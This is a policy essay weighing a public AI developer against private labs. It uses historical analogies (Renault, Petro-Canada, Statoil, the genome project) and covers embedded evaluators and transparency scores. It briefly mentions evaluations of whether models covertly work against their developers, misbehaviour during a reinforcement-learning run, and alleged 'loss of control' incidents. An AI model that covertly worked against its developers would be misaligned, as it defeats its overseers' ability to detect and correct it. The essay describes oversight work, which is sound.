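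Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it still has an incentive to keep Anthropic satisfied.

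METR's arrangement is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can challenge the redactions in public.

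OpenAI did not announce its own programme until mid-November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares the main arrangements at the two companies.

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from its models and practices | Six people; can publish without approval, subject to redactions |
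| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; can explain the limits of its access |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
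| OpenAI | Goodfire | Internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Critics thought OpenAI had promised more than this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

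Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of the terms on publication. OpenAI may remove confidential information but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but he notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. The accord asks only for an independent evaluator, so a company can satisfy it with much less than an employee's access. This common minimum may have made it easier for OpenAI to retreat from Altman's stronger pledge.

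Anthropic gave outside evaluators more access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Competition had helped to bring the evaluators in, but it also led Anthropic to redact most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

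Even so, METR's access to the private report changed what the public could learn. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in August Anthropic publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

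### What a public tester could do without building a model

Early in 2026, METR ran the nearest thing AI has to a crash-test programme. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Except where the report notes otherwise, redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The report covered the same kind of risk at four companies in the same month, so its findings are easier to compare than those of separate reports by evaluators the companies chose themselves. A government could pay for such an exercise every year without training a model.

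It would also be much cheaper. Ten embedded teams of six people, at an assumed $1 million per person, would cost $60 million a year. That is about a fifteenth of the roughly $900 million needed for one training run of Grok 4's estimated size, although the testers would also need computing power. Public money would also avoid the problem of companies paying their own examiners. A public developer would be a poor choice to run the tests because it would be grading its competitors.

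Neither a public tester nor a public developer could force a private company to open its training records. That takes legislation, or enough pressure to make refusing worse for the company than complying. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that the leading proposals in Congress included continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reports, but that lawmakers had not agreed on what to put in a final bill. Courts may also add pressure. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control".

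A public developer could still supply training records with no trade secrets to protect, which testers would otherwise have to negotiate for. Evaluators could try out their methods on those records and publish most of the evidence, removing only what would help an attacker. The developer's models would have to be close to the frontier to help with incidents like the Hugging Face attack, whereas a tester with legal access to private models could study those incidents directly.

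## Showing that a practice is feasible and informing the regulator

Companies often oppose a proposed rule by saying that no firm could follow it and stay in business. A public firm can weaken that objection by adopting the practice and staying in business. Unions, rivals or legislators can then point to it when they ask other firms to do the same. The state may also learn from running a firm what the work costs and how people do it, which would help it write rules for private companies.

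### Renault and the fourth week of paid leave

France nationalised the carmaker Renault in January 1945, after accusing its owner, Louis Renault, of working for the German occupiers. The company still competed with private carmakers such as Citroën and Peugeot and had to earn most of its income by selling cars.

Employees in France had been legally entitled to two weeks of paid leave since 1936. In September 1955 Renault signed an agreement with its unions that added a third week and annual pay rises, and other large firms soon signed similar agreements. Parliament voted on 28 February 1956 to extend the third week to employees generally, according to a chronology by IHS CGT Rhône (2017), a trade-union history institute.

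On 29 December 1962 Renault agreed with some of its unions on a fourth week of paid leave. This time the practice spread mainly through bargaining. The coal mines, which the state also owned, signed in spring 1963, and agreements for single companies and whole trades followed. *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires sociales* (Viron, 1968), a Senate report on a bill to give everyone four weeks, estimated that these agreements covered 85% of employees by May 1968. The other 15%, about 2.3 million people, included farm workers, service staff and shop assistants. They had to wait for a law in May 1969.

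The 1956 law had given workers under 18 four weeks of leave when adults had three, but they lost this advantage wherever adults got four weeks too. The National Assembly wanted bargaining to decide any extra leave for young workers. Viron's committee wanted to put it in the law, because bargaining had already failed to reach 2.3 million people.

### How much was due to state ownership

State ownership probably helped. A state-owned company went first both times, and the next company to grant the fourth week was also state-owned. Renault's managers had no private shareholders to object to the cost.

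But the unions were strong in the same places. The CGT, then France's largest union confederation, had many members at Renault's main factory outside Paris. Strikes broke out in Nantes and Saint-Nazaire in summer 1955, shortly before the first agreement, and the coal agreement followed a miners' strike of about five weeks. A large private company facing the same unions might have made similar concessions.

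Economic growth also made the concessions cheap. Increasing leave from three weeks to four cuts an employee's working year from 49 weeks to 48. If annual pay stays the same, each week of work costs about 2.1% more (49 ÷ 48 ≈ 1.021). French output per hour was growing by roughly 5% a year, so about five months of growth offset the cost of the extra week.

Politics explains much of the difference in speed between the two laws. A Socialist-led government took office at the start of February 1956, and Senate committee records show that the National Assembly passed its paid-leave bill under an urgent procedure. The law on the fourth week came more than six years after Renault's agreement, under right-wing governments.

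Renault was also not the first employer to grant a month of leave. Viron notes that some groups, especially staff on monthly salaries, already had one in 1962. Renault extended the benefit to its factory workers and gave other unions an agreement to copy. State ownership probably brought the fourth week forward by some years, but French workers would likely have won it anyway.

### AI practices that a public developer could prove feasible

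Renault's example was hard to dismiss because the company sold cars in the same market as private firms. A private AI company could more easily dismiss the example of a public developer that depended on grants. How much a public developer's example would influence private companies depends on the practice.

One possible practice is to hold back every new model until outside testers have finished their work. Companies already let outsiders test some models before release, so the main objection is financial. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a mid-2026 essay by a former White House staffer who was about to join OpenAI, explains that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If this period would last 26 weeks and rivals end it on a fixed date, a four-week delay removes about 15% of it. That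 is a far more serious loss than a 2% rise in labour costs, and a company that waits alone bears all of it.

A public developer could show that a company can survive a four-week delay for testing only if it depended on sales itself and was close enough to the frontier to lose customers by waiting. If it gave its models away, it would show only that testers can finish in four weeks, which would still help a regulator set a realistic deadline.

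Training only on permitted data is one of the easier practices to demonstrate without a frontier model. Apertus's developers have already shown that it is possible to honour website owners' objections even for text collected years earlier. Companies can reply that losing the data would harm a much more capable model more. A public developer could test this by training pairs of models at several sizes, one with the disputed text and one without. If the performance gap stayed small as the models grew, the companies' objection would be weaker, although the pattern might not continue up to frontier size.

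A public developer could publish incident reports at almost any level of model capability. It could describe each serious failure, its cause and the repair, which would show how much detail a report can include without helping attackers. But a weak model would not produce the most worrying incidents. Private companies also fear that a detailed report will be used against them in court. Governments often have partial immunity from lawsuits, so a public developer's experience would do little to reassure a private company's lawyers.

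AI also has no close equivalent to the French unions, which could take Renault's agreement to the next employer and demand the same terms. Government purchasing departments could partly fill this role by requiring suppliers to follow a practice that a public developer had shown to be feasible. Hyperdimensional suggests a similar incentive, with governments buying models only from companies that have a safety certificate.

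### Rules that require the best available technique

Environmental law has a more formal way to turn one firm's practice into a duty for others. The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive requires large factories and power stations to meet standards derived from the "best available techniques". The best technique is the most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. It counts as available once someone has developed it far enough to be economically and technically viable for the industry.

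Officials, companies and environmental groups exchange data on how existing plants perform. The European Commission then publishes the emission levels that plants can achieve with the best techniques, and existing plants generally have four years to comply. An operator can use any technique that achieves the required result, and can ask for a looser limit if local conditions would make the cost disproportionate to the benefit.

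American water-pollution law allows the regulator to base limits on the best plant in an industry instead of the average one, and courts have accepted that a pilot plant can show what is possible. A public firm could supply such evidence. In the 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency sponsored tests of scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from smoke, at the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority's Shawnee coal plant in Kentucky. Many power companies complained at the time that scrubbers were unreliable. In 1979, the agency set standards for new coal plants that in practice required scrubbers or similar equipment. The Shawnee tests were only one source of evidence, since private utilities and Japanese companies were also running scrubbers.

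An AI rule of this type could require frontier developers to match the best safety practice anyone had used on a model of similar capability, if a company of their size could afford it. A public developer near the frontier would then serve as the pilot plant, showing which practices are feasible. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, so regulators have some basis for comparing developers' methods.

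A known weakness of such rules is that a private company that invents a better safeguard may keep quiet about it if it is expensive, because disclosing it would give the regulator a reason to make it compulsory. A public developer would have less reason to hide the safeguard, since it would have no profits to protect.

But AI safety is harder to measure than pollution. An inspector can measure the sulphur dioxide leaving a chimney, while an AI rule might have to prescribe steps such as four weeks of outside testing, which a company could carry out badly. AI methods also change much faster than pollution controls. The EU aims to review each set of best techniques for controlling pollution about every eight years, while Hyperdimensional warned that an AI safety standard written in mid-2026 might be irrelevant by September.

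### Petro-Canada as a "window on the industry"

A regulator that wants to require an affordable practice needs to know its cost, which companies have a reason to exaggerate. Canada faced a similar problem with oil. Around the time of the 1973 oil crisis, the industry drastically lowered its estimates of the country's reserves, and the government began to doubt what the companies, many of them American-owned, were telling it. The government founded Petro-Canada in 1975, partly to get better information.

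*Petro-Canada* (1981), a study by staff of the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, separates two ideas that people often confused. As a yardstick, the company would have done for oil what Roosevelt wanted public power projects to do for electricity. As a "window on the industry", it would give officials technical advice and a general understanding of the business.

GAO concluded that Petro-Canada worked as a window but could not have worked as a yardstick, because it received public money and loan guarantees, had a special right to take a share in some exploration permits, and invested in projects that private firms considered unprofitable. An economist cited in the study replied that firms in one industry pay similar prices for many of the things they use, so one firm's costs provide a good deal of information about the others'. By 1981 the question had little practical importance, because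 Canadian law required every oil company to report its finances, production and plans.

Petro-Canada gave the government some information that those reports did not. It was a partner in the Hibernia oil discovery off Newfoundland, and a government official told GAO that it was more open about the find than the private partners. It also gave the government faster and fuller comments on the effects of the 1980 National Energy Program. But it had no inside knowledge of how other companies worked. When the board of one joint venture discussed the venture's relations with the government, Petro-Canada's representatives left the meeting. GAO suggested that the government could get the same advice by hiring former industry staff or consultants, possibly at a much lower cost.

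*Petro-Canada* (Halpern, Plourde and Waverman, 1988), a study for the Economic Council of Canada, is more critical. It points out that the company's founding law never mentioned the window role, so nobody had defined its limits. A Petro-Canada executive even used the role to justify owning refineries and petrol stations. Wilbert Hopper, who ran the company, admitted that the government did not use the window "widely".

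Halpern and colleagues worried mainly about a conflict of interest. Petro-Canada officials helped to design the 1980 energy programme, which offered the most generous grants to Canadian-owned companies that explored remote areas, such as Petro-Canada itself. The programme also reserved a 25% interest in oil and gas developments on federal land for the state, and most people expected Petro-Canada to receive much of it. Halpern and colleagues did not allege any impropriety, but they recommended ending the company's role as an adviser. A public AI developer could face the same conflict. If it trained only on permitted data, for example, it would gain from advising the government to impose that rule on its competitors.

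Petro-Canada also tried to prove that new sources of oil and gas were worth developing. GAO credited it with speeding up exploration in the Arctic and off the east coast, and with encouraging private investment by sharing the cost and risk. Its more ambitious technical projects went less well. Of the seven that Halpern and colleagues name, including oil-sands plants and Arctic gas schemes, only two got beyond the design stage. One went ahead after a written order from the government and the other after tax and royalty concessions, so neither was good evidence that a private company could do the same without help.

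### Statoil and the Norwegian regulators

Norway's parliament created a state oil company, Statoil, and a separate regulator, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, in the same vote on 14 June 1972, according to the industry association Offshore Norge. Farouk Al-Kasim, an Iraqi geologist, helped shape Norwegian policy. While working in Iraq for a consortium of foreign oil companies, he had seen that much of its power came from the knowledge of its mostly British and American experts. *The Iraqi Connection* (Thomassen, 2025) quotes his view that the state had to drill wells itself, "getting its fingers dirty", or it would become too distant from the business.

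Statoil drilled wells, but the state did not always know what was happening inside its own company. In the 1980s, the expansion of Statoil's refinery at Mongstad went far over budget. Managers knew from 1985 that the budget of 4.2 billion kroner would not be enough, but according to Industriminne (2019), a website on Norwegian industrial history, the board did not find out until June 1987. Industriminne also reports that the affair led to a government White Paper and to the chief executive's resignation in January 1988.

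The same thing happened a generation later, after Statoil had sold some of its shares to private investors and renamed itself Equinor. NewsInEnglish.no's *‘Scandal’ losses in US haunt Equinor* (2020) reported that the company had lost enormous sums in the United States without state officials knowing. State financial authorities had recommended more detailed reports on the American business, but Equinor refused and, according to the article, the oil ministry did not back the authorities.

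Norwegian officials learned much of what they knew from sources other than Statoil. Thurber and Istad found in *Norway's Evolving Champion* that civil servants systematically built up "their own independent competence", which they could already draw on when companies made the first commercial discovery. IMD's business-school case study *Statoil* adds that companies' licence applications gave officials ample information. The Ministry of Industry also hired Al-Kasim as its first petroleum geologist a few years before Statoil existed, and he later became a director at the regulator. Industriminne describes how Statoil itself had to learn the trade partly by training its staff at other companies.

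Thurber and Istad credit Statoil with important technical advances. It could invest for the long term and, because the state fully backed it, suffered few consequences when it failed. The same freedom contributed to overruns. This record suggests that a public AI developer might be better at trying out new safety methods than at telling the government what those methods would cost a private company.

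### Government testing institutes as an alternative

The oil cases support critics who think the state can get the knowledge it needs without owning a developer. In AI, the main alternative is a government testing institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, argues that the state does better as a referee than as the main player. Like the Competitive Enterprise Institute, he expects government developers to be slow. He is arguing against nationalisation, but slowness would also make a public developer less informative, because officials would be learning from models that the leading companies had already replaced. A testing institute can study the leading models and find out whether a particular model could help with a cyberattack and whether its safeguards work.

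In 2026 the American institute, CAISI, had trouble doing this work. After forcing the shutdown of Fable over security fears, the administration apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. Hyperdimensional says that CAISI's staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of this period and could not communicate with other agencies. Officials had also hired a new director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then dismissed him within days. According to the essay, neither the companies nor the administration knew what a model had to achieve before general release. The essay's author was about to join OpenAI and so had an interest in faster releases, but the trouble at CAISI would also be a serious problem for supporters of strict testing. A public developer would not necessarily have done better, since the same officials could have stopped its work.

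Even a well-run institute sees only part of what companies do. No British law requires a company to hand over an unreleased model, so the AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation. Testers who receive a nearly finished model cannot watch its behaviour develop during training, a point Apollo Research made about the attack on Hugging Face. The greatest concern in Hyperdimensional is models that companies use internally to speed up their own AI research, because a published safety framework gives little information about how that work is going. The table compares an institute with other ways a government could learn about the industry.

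| What the government wants to know | Testing institute | Disclosure law | Public developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a private model can do | Yes, with access | Only what the company has tested | No |
| How a company uses unreleased models | Only if the company lets testers in | Yes, if the law asks | No |
| How dangerous behaviour develops in training | Rarely | Partly, from the company's account | Yes, in its own models |
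| What a safeguard costs | Rarely | Yes, but the figures are hard to check | Yes, for its own models |

A public developer would add most to the regulator's knowledge of training and costs. Suppose a company claims that a safeguard would double the price of running its model. Engineers who have built such a safeguard could say which part of the claim was plausible, while testers who haven't may struggle to dispute it. Sitaraman and Pascal similarly argue for employing AI specialists in government, who could build public systems and judge private ones more accurately.

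A testing institute could gain some of this experience by training its own experimental models. For instance, it could give a model a known fault and check whether its tests detect the fault. With no products to sell, the institute would also avoid the conflict of interest that worried Halpern and colleagues.

A testing institute would have the same difficulty recruiting as a public developer. Partly for that reason, Hyperdimensional proposes government-licensed private auditors. At first these auditors would mostly check whether companies were following their own safety frameworks. The essay acknowledges that this limit is a fair criticism and expresses hope that the auditors would develop common standards over time.

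A public developer would not have to be quite as close to the frontier to inform a regulator as it would to prove that a company can afford to delay a release. If a rule takes two years to write, a developer one year behind the leaders will probably have met the relevant problems before the rule takes effect. A one-year lag would be too long in an emergency like the one over Fable, when officials needed people who could examine the model itself within days.

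## Transparency: what the public genome project did to its private rival

When a public developer publishes its data and methods, both regulators and rivals can read them, and the rivals' own secrets may become less valuable. Something similar happened in the race to read the human genome, the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. A public project gave its results away while a private company, Celera Genomics, tried to sell access to the same information.

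The public effort, the Human Genome Project, began in the United States in 1990 and eventually included laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid for about 90% of the work on human DNA.

### The Bermuda Principles

In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of human DNA, which means reading its letters in order. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had led the sequencing of a small worm. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) explains that worm researchers shared results before publication to catch errors and avoid repeating each other's work. Sulston and Waterston wanted the same rule for human DNA. Under it, laboratories would put every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters online, preferably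 daily, and send finished sequences to public databases immediately. The American agencies' earlier rule had allowed six months.

Rapid release also made it harder to patent genes whose function nobody knew, since an inventor usually cannot patent something already public. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* adds that no laboratory was to get the data before the others.

Some leading scientists disliked the Bermuda Principles, as the rules became known. Maynard Olson, who had mapped the yeast genome, argued that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check whether its machines had worked properly. Craig Venter, who later ran Celera, objected to imposing daily release on every laboratory. In 1997, some centres were still releasing data only every three months, despite the rule.

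Funders then pressured the countries that held back. Germany allowed its scientists to keep their data confidential for up to six months, and had promised a group of drug companies privileged access for three months after that. In March 1997 two senior American officials warned the German research ministry that such restrictions would mean Germany was not really taking part in the project. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories from the arrangement. Japan received a milder letter and complied without adopting a formal policy.

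The drug maker Merck had chosen rapid release before the Bermuda meeting. It feared that other firms' patents on gene fragments would obstruct its research, so in 1994 it launched a project to make such fragments public. Waterston's team released them within 48 hours and had published about 163,000 by August 1995. Merck earned its money from drugs, so it lost little by giving away the sequences.

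### Celera enters the race

Venter's plan for a private genome company, Celera, became public in May 1998. Celera would use new, faster machines to read random fragments of the whole genome, then fit them together by computer. This skipped the slow mapping stage that the public project relied on. Celera proposed to release data every three months, sell subscriptions to its database and patent a limited number of genes.

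The public project sped up in response. The Wellcome Trust promised more money, and the project concentrated its work in five large centres and bought the same type of machine as Celera. It moved its target for a finished sequence from 2005 to 2003 and planned a rougher draft for 2001. The private company thus affected the public project's speed, much as competition with Canadian Pacific seems to have improved Canadian National.

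Celera's arrival also led to calls for Congress to stop paying for the public project. At a hearing in June 1998, Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the work, called Celera's plan for quarterly release "commendable" but pointed out that nothing bound the company to it and that new managers or impatient shareholders could end it. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, daily release, which had divided scientists two years earlier, became a main argument for continuing the public project.

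On 26 June 2000 President Clinton announced at the White House, with Venter and Collins beside him, that both teams had completed a first survey of the genome. The teams published separately in February 2001, the public project in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*. *Science* let Celera keep its data on its own website instead of depositing them in the public database. Academic researchers could download up to a million letters a week for free, but at that rate downloading the whole genome would take more than 50 years. They could get more by signing an agreement not to pass the data on. Companies needed a subscription or a licence.

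Anyone could use the public project's data without such terms, and Celera did. As the public sequence improved, customers had less reason to pay for a private one. The public project had made secrecy much less profitable, though it had not persuaded Celera that sharing was right. Venter left in early 2002 as Celera turned towards developing drugs. In 2005 the company ended its subscription business and gave its sequence data to the public database.

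### What Celera's restrictions cost other researchers

The economist Heidi Williams measured the effect of Celera's terms in a 2013 study, *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*. In 2001 Celera had sequenced roughly 1,700 genes that the public project had not. Researchers could get these sequences only from Celera until the public project sequenced the same genes, which it did by 2003.

Williams compared these genes with others that had been public from the start, including genes that the public project first sequenced in the same year. For each gene, she counted later papers on its links to human traits and diseases and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test. She also followed the Celera genes over time to see whether research on them increased once they became public. This comparison removes the effect of any permanent difference between the two groups, such as one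 having more medically important genes.

Celera's terms reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by roughly 20 to 30%. The restrictions lasted two years at most, but work on those genes still lagged years afterwards.

The main doubt is whether the genes Celera held were simply less interesting. Olson later complained that the public project had not prioritized genes when choosing what to sequence, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer. But some laboratories did pursue well-known disease genes early, so Williams's second comparison is important to her case.

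In a 2019 study with Bhaven Sampat, Williams found that, on average, patents on human genes had no important effect on later research. A patent has to describe what it covers, whereas Celera restricted access to the information itself. In this respect, an AI company that keeps its training data and methods private is more like Celera than like a patent owner.

Williams's result supports the claim that a fully open public model would help outside researchers, including those who study safety. It provides little evidence about industry norms, because she measured what other people did with the genes, not whether Celera or any other company became more open.

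### Whether private firms adopted rapid release

Rapid data release became common in publicly funded genomics. The NIH made it a condition of later grants, and other funders, some of them private, adopted similar policies.

Companies that paid for their own research never had to follow such a rule, and their behaviour depended on what they sold. In 1999 ten drug companies joined the Wellcome Trust in paying for a public catalogue of common genetic variations, which all of them could use to develop drugs. Myriad Genetics, which sold tests for inherited breast cancer risk, stopped contributing its findings to a public database in the mid-2000s and built a private one, which helped it interpret patients' results better than its competitors could.

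OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so their position resembles Celera's or Myriad's. A company that earns its money from cloud computing or processors is closer to Merck, because free models may increase demand for what it sells. A public AI developer could therefore find private allies for open release, but probably not among the companies whose secrecy its supporters most want to change.

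A government could also copy the genome funders by requiring any company that uses a public supercomputer to document its training. This would affect only companies that wanted the computing time.

### Disclosure by AI companies

AI companies have no equivalent of the Bermuda Principles. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry had not settled on transparency norms and was systematically opaque in important areas.

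Academic researchers measure this opacity with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of about 41, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The table shows the scores of five large American developers.

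| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these five | 38 | 50 | 38 |

The drop in 2025 partly reflects a harder test. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged and made several others stricter. In 2024 the companies also prepared their own reports, often adding new information, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile reports for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic.

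But some companies disclosed less than before. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Meta stopped saying how many processors it had used. Mistral's main model in 2024 had open weights, but the one it put forward in 2025 did not. These reversals support Collins's warning that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise of openness when its business changes.

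Companies were most secretive about how they built their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 out of 34 on questions about data, computing and other inputs. Releasing weights did not guarantee openness about the rest. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all offered open-weight models but scored about 30 overall. Only four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before release and published the results with the model, and only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

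IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. It even published what its model cost, about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. This shows that a private company can disclose almost everything and stay in business, although a company with a cheap model has fewer secrets to protect than one at the frontier. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers and engineers can use such information. Wan and colleagues suggest that this gives the three companies a stronger incentive to disclose, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

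Openness by one developer has not been enough to make the others more open. The open StarCoder project got the top score of 85 in 2024, but most of the companies scored in both years did worse in 2025. Law may do more, because it also applies to companies that would rather stay silent. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues expect this to raise future scores. One of them helped write the EU's code of practice, so he is not a neutral judge of European policy.

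### What a fully documented public model would add

The Index scores only companies, so it leaves out Apertus, although the Swiss team published its training code and the means to rebuild its data. If the Index included such a project, journalists and customers could see which questions a public developer had answered and ask private companies for the same information.

Full documentation would also let outsiders check claims they currently have to accept. Tan and colleagues argue that when a developer releases only a model's weights, researchers can observe its behaviour but cannot fully explain it or verify safety claims. With the training data, they could look for the cause of a failure and test whether removing certain documents prevents it.

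Test scores are a simple example. If a model's training data included the exam questions, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their tests. Suppose researchers find that half the questions on a test were in a public model's training data, and that the model answers 80% of those correctly but only 60% of the rest. Its overall score is 70%, ten points higher than its score on unfamiliar questions. A customer could then ask a private company for the same breakdown, and the company could refuse but could not easily claim that the calculation was impossible.

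A public example weakens some of companies' reasons for secrecy more than others. Google told Wan and colleagues that the industry lacked standard methods for reporting environmental impact. A public developer of almost any size could help by publishing a method and applying it to its own models. Anthropic's usual answer, given for 27 of the 100 questions, was that the information was proprietary. No public example can refute that, because the company is protecting a real commercial advantage.

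Google also argued that figures for computing power and model size, combined with other disclosures, could reveal its methods. A public developer could test this claim by giving an independent team the same figures for one of the developer's own models and seeing how much of the training method the team could work out. The result would be more convincing if the model were close to the frontier, where companies believe their methods are most valuable.

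### Why one release would not end a company's advantage

The public genome project reduced the value of Celera's data. One person's DNA differs only slightly from another's, so a good public sequence could replace most of a private one. AI models, by contrast, are separate products, so publishing everything about a public model does not reveal what data OpenAI used or how well its safeguards work.

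The genome also stayed the same, so the public project had to sequence it only once. Once a stretch of it was public and accurate, nobody could sell exclusive access to it. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a public developer would have to keep documenting new models for its disclosures to stay relevant.

A delay would therefore have a different effect in AI. Suppose a public developer always rediscovers and publishes the leading companies' methods a year after the companies find them. Each method would stop giving the companies an advantage after a year, but by then they would have new secret methods. If most methods became obsolete within six months anyway, publishing them after a year would hardly affect the companies' profits.

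A public developer would therefore have to be no more than a few months behind the frontier to make secrecy less profitable. It could be much further behind and still make secrecy harder to defend, at least on matters such as data sources and energy use. Apertus is too far behind to make secrecy less profitable, but it can already make it harder to defend.

Private companies could also use the public developer's work and publish nothing in return, as Celera used the public sequence. The genome project's funders could threaten to exclude their own laboratories for secrecy, but they had no such power over Celera. A public AI developer that published everything would also lack that power over its rivals.

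### Information that should stay secret

The genome project could publish almost everything because a typical human's DNA sequence was of little use to anyone who wanted to do harm. A frontier AI developer holds more dangerous information. Detailed results from testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons might help someone build one, and a full description of the model's safeguards could help people get around them. Open weights can also be misused, and Google warned that disclosing the sources of its training data could help attackers plant harmful material in them.

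A public developer near the frontier would have to withhold some of this information. It would be least open about dangerous capabilities and safeguards, the subjects on which outsiders most want private companies to disclose more. It could give approved testers full access and publish their conclusions, but METR already works at Anthropic on similar terms.

Companies sometimes cite security as a reason for silence when they could safely disclose something useful. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their models from theft found that 11 had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 Index, 8 of the 13 companies described their measures, some for the first time. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security when declining to answer other questions. Wan and colleagues believe that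 a description at this level of detail weakens a company's security little, if at all. Some of these companies disclosed their measures because academics had asked and were going to publish the scores.

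## Access: public provision as a minimum that rivals must match

Full documentation mainly helps people who can understand it, such as researchers and regulators. A public developer could influence private companies more directly by offering everyone a usable model on fixed terms. Private companies would then have to offer something better to keep their customers.

The law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott set out the general theory in their 2019 book *The Public Option*. In their account, a public option must be open to everyone at a reasonable price. Public libraries and the post office are examples. Bookshops and couriers survive by offering what the public service doesn't, such as an immediate copy of a new novel or faster delivery. Schneier applied the idea to AI in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* in 2024, two years before he and Nathan Sanders proposed their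 "competitive baseline". He called the public model an "implicit standard" and wanted it to cover ethical development practices as well as price and quality.

### From a guaranteed offer to better private terms

Public provision works as a minimum only if the government makes an offer that people can rely on, customers can accept it, and private companies respond by improving their own terms.

A government can promise universal access more easily than it can pay for it. Suppose 100 million people each use a million tokens a month, and running the public model costs $0.50 per million tokens. The service would cost $600 million a year, or $18 billion if the model cost 30 times as much to run. If legislators funded only part of this, the developer would have to limit use. Schneier writes that a public AI agency would have to decide, among other things, how to share scarce computing power.

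Customers may also find it hard to switch. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can change to another in a minute, but a company that has built software around one model has to retest that software with the new one. Often someone else chooses for the user, such as an employer that picks one AI system for all its staff.

Even when customers can leave, a private company may decide not to compete for them. Suppose it has 1,000 customers who each pay $20 a month and cost $8 to serve, so it makes a profit of $12,000 a month. Cutting the price to $15 would keep all of them but reduce the profit to $7,000. The company makes more by keeping the price at $20 unless it would lose more than about 42% of its customers. It could also offer a discount only to people who threaten to leave. Either way, most of its customers would keep paying the old price.

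### Municipal broadband

Hundreds of American communities run their own internet networks, usually in competition with a private cable or telephone company, and their prices are often low. In 2018 David Talbot, Kira Hessekiel and Danielle Kehl compared the cheapest basic plans of 27 community-owned fibre networks with those of private rivals in the same places. They averaged the cost over four years to include installation charges and the end of introductory offers. The community network was cheapest in 23 places, by between 2.9% and 50%. The comparison does not show whether private companies changed their offers in response.

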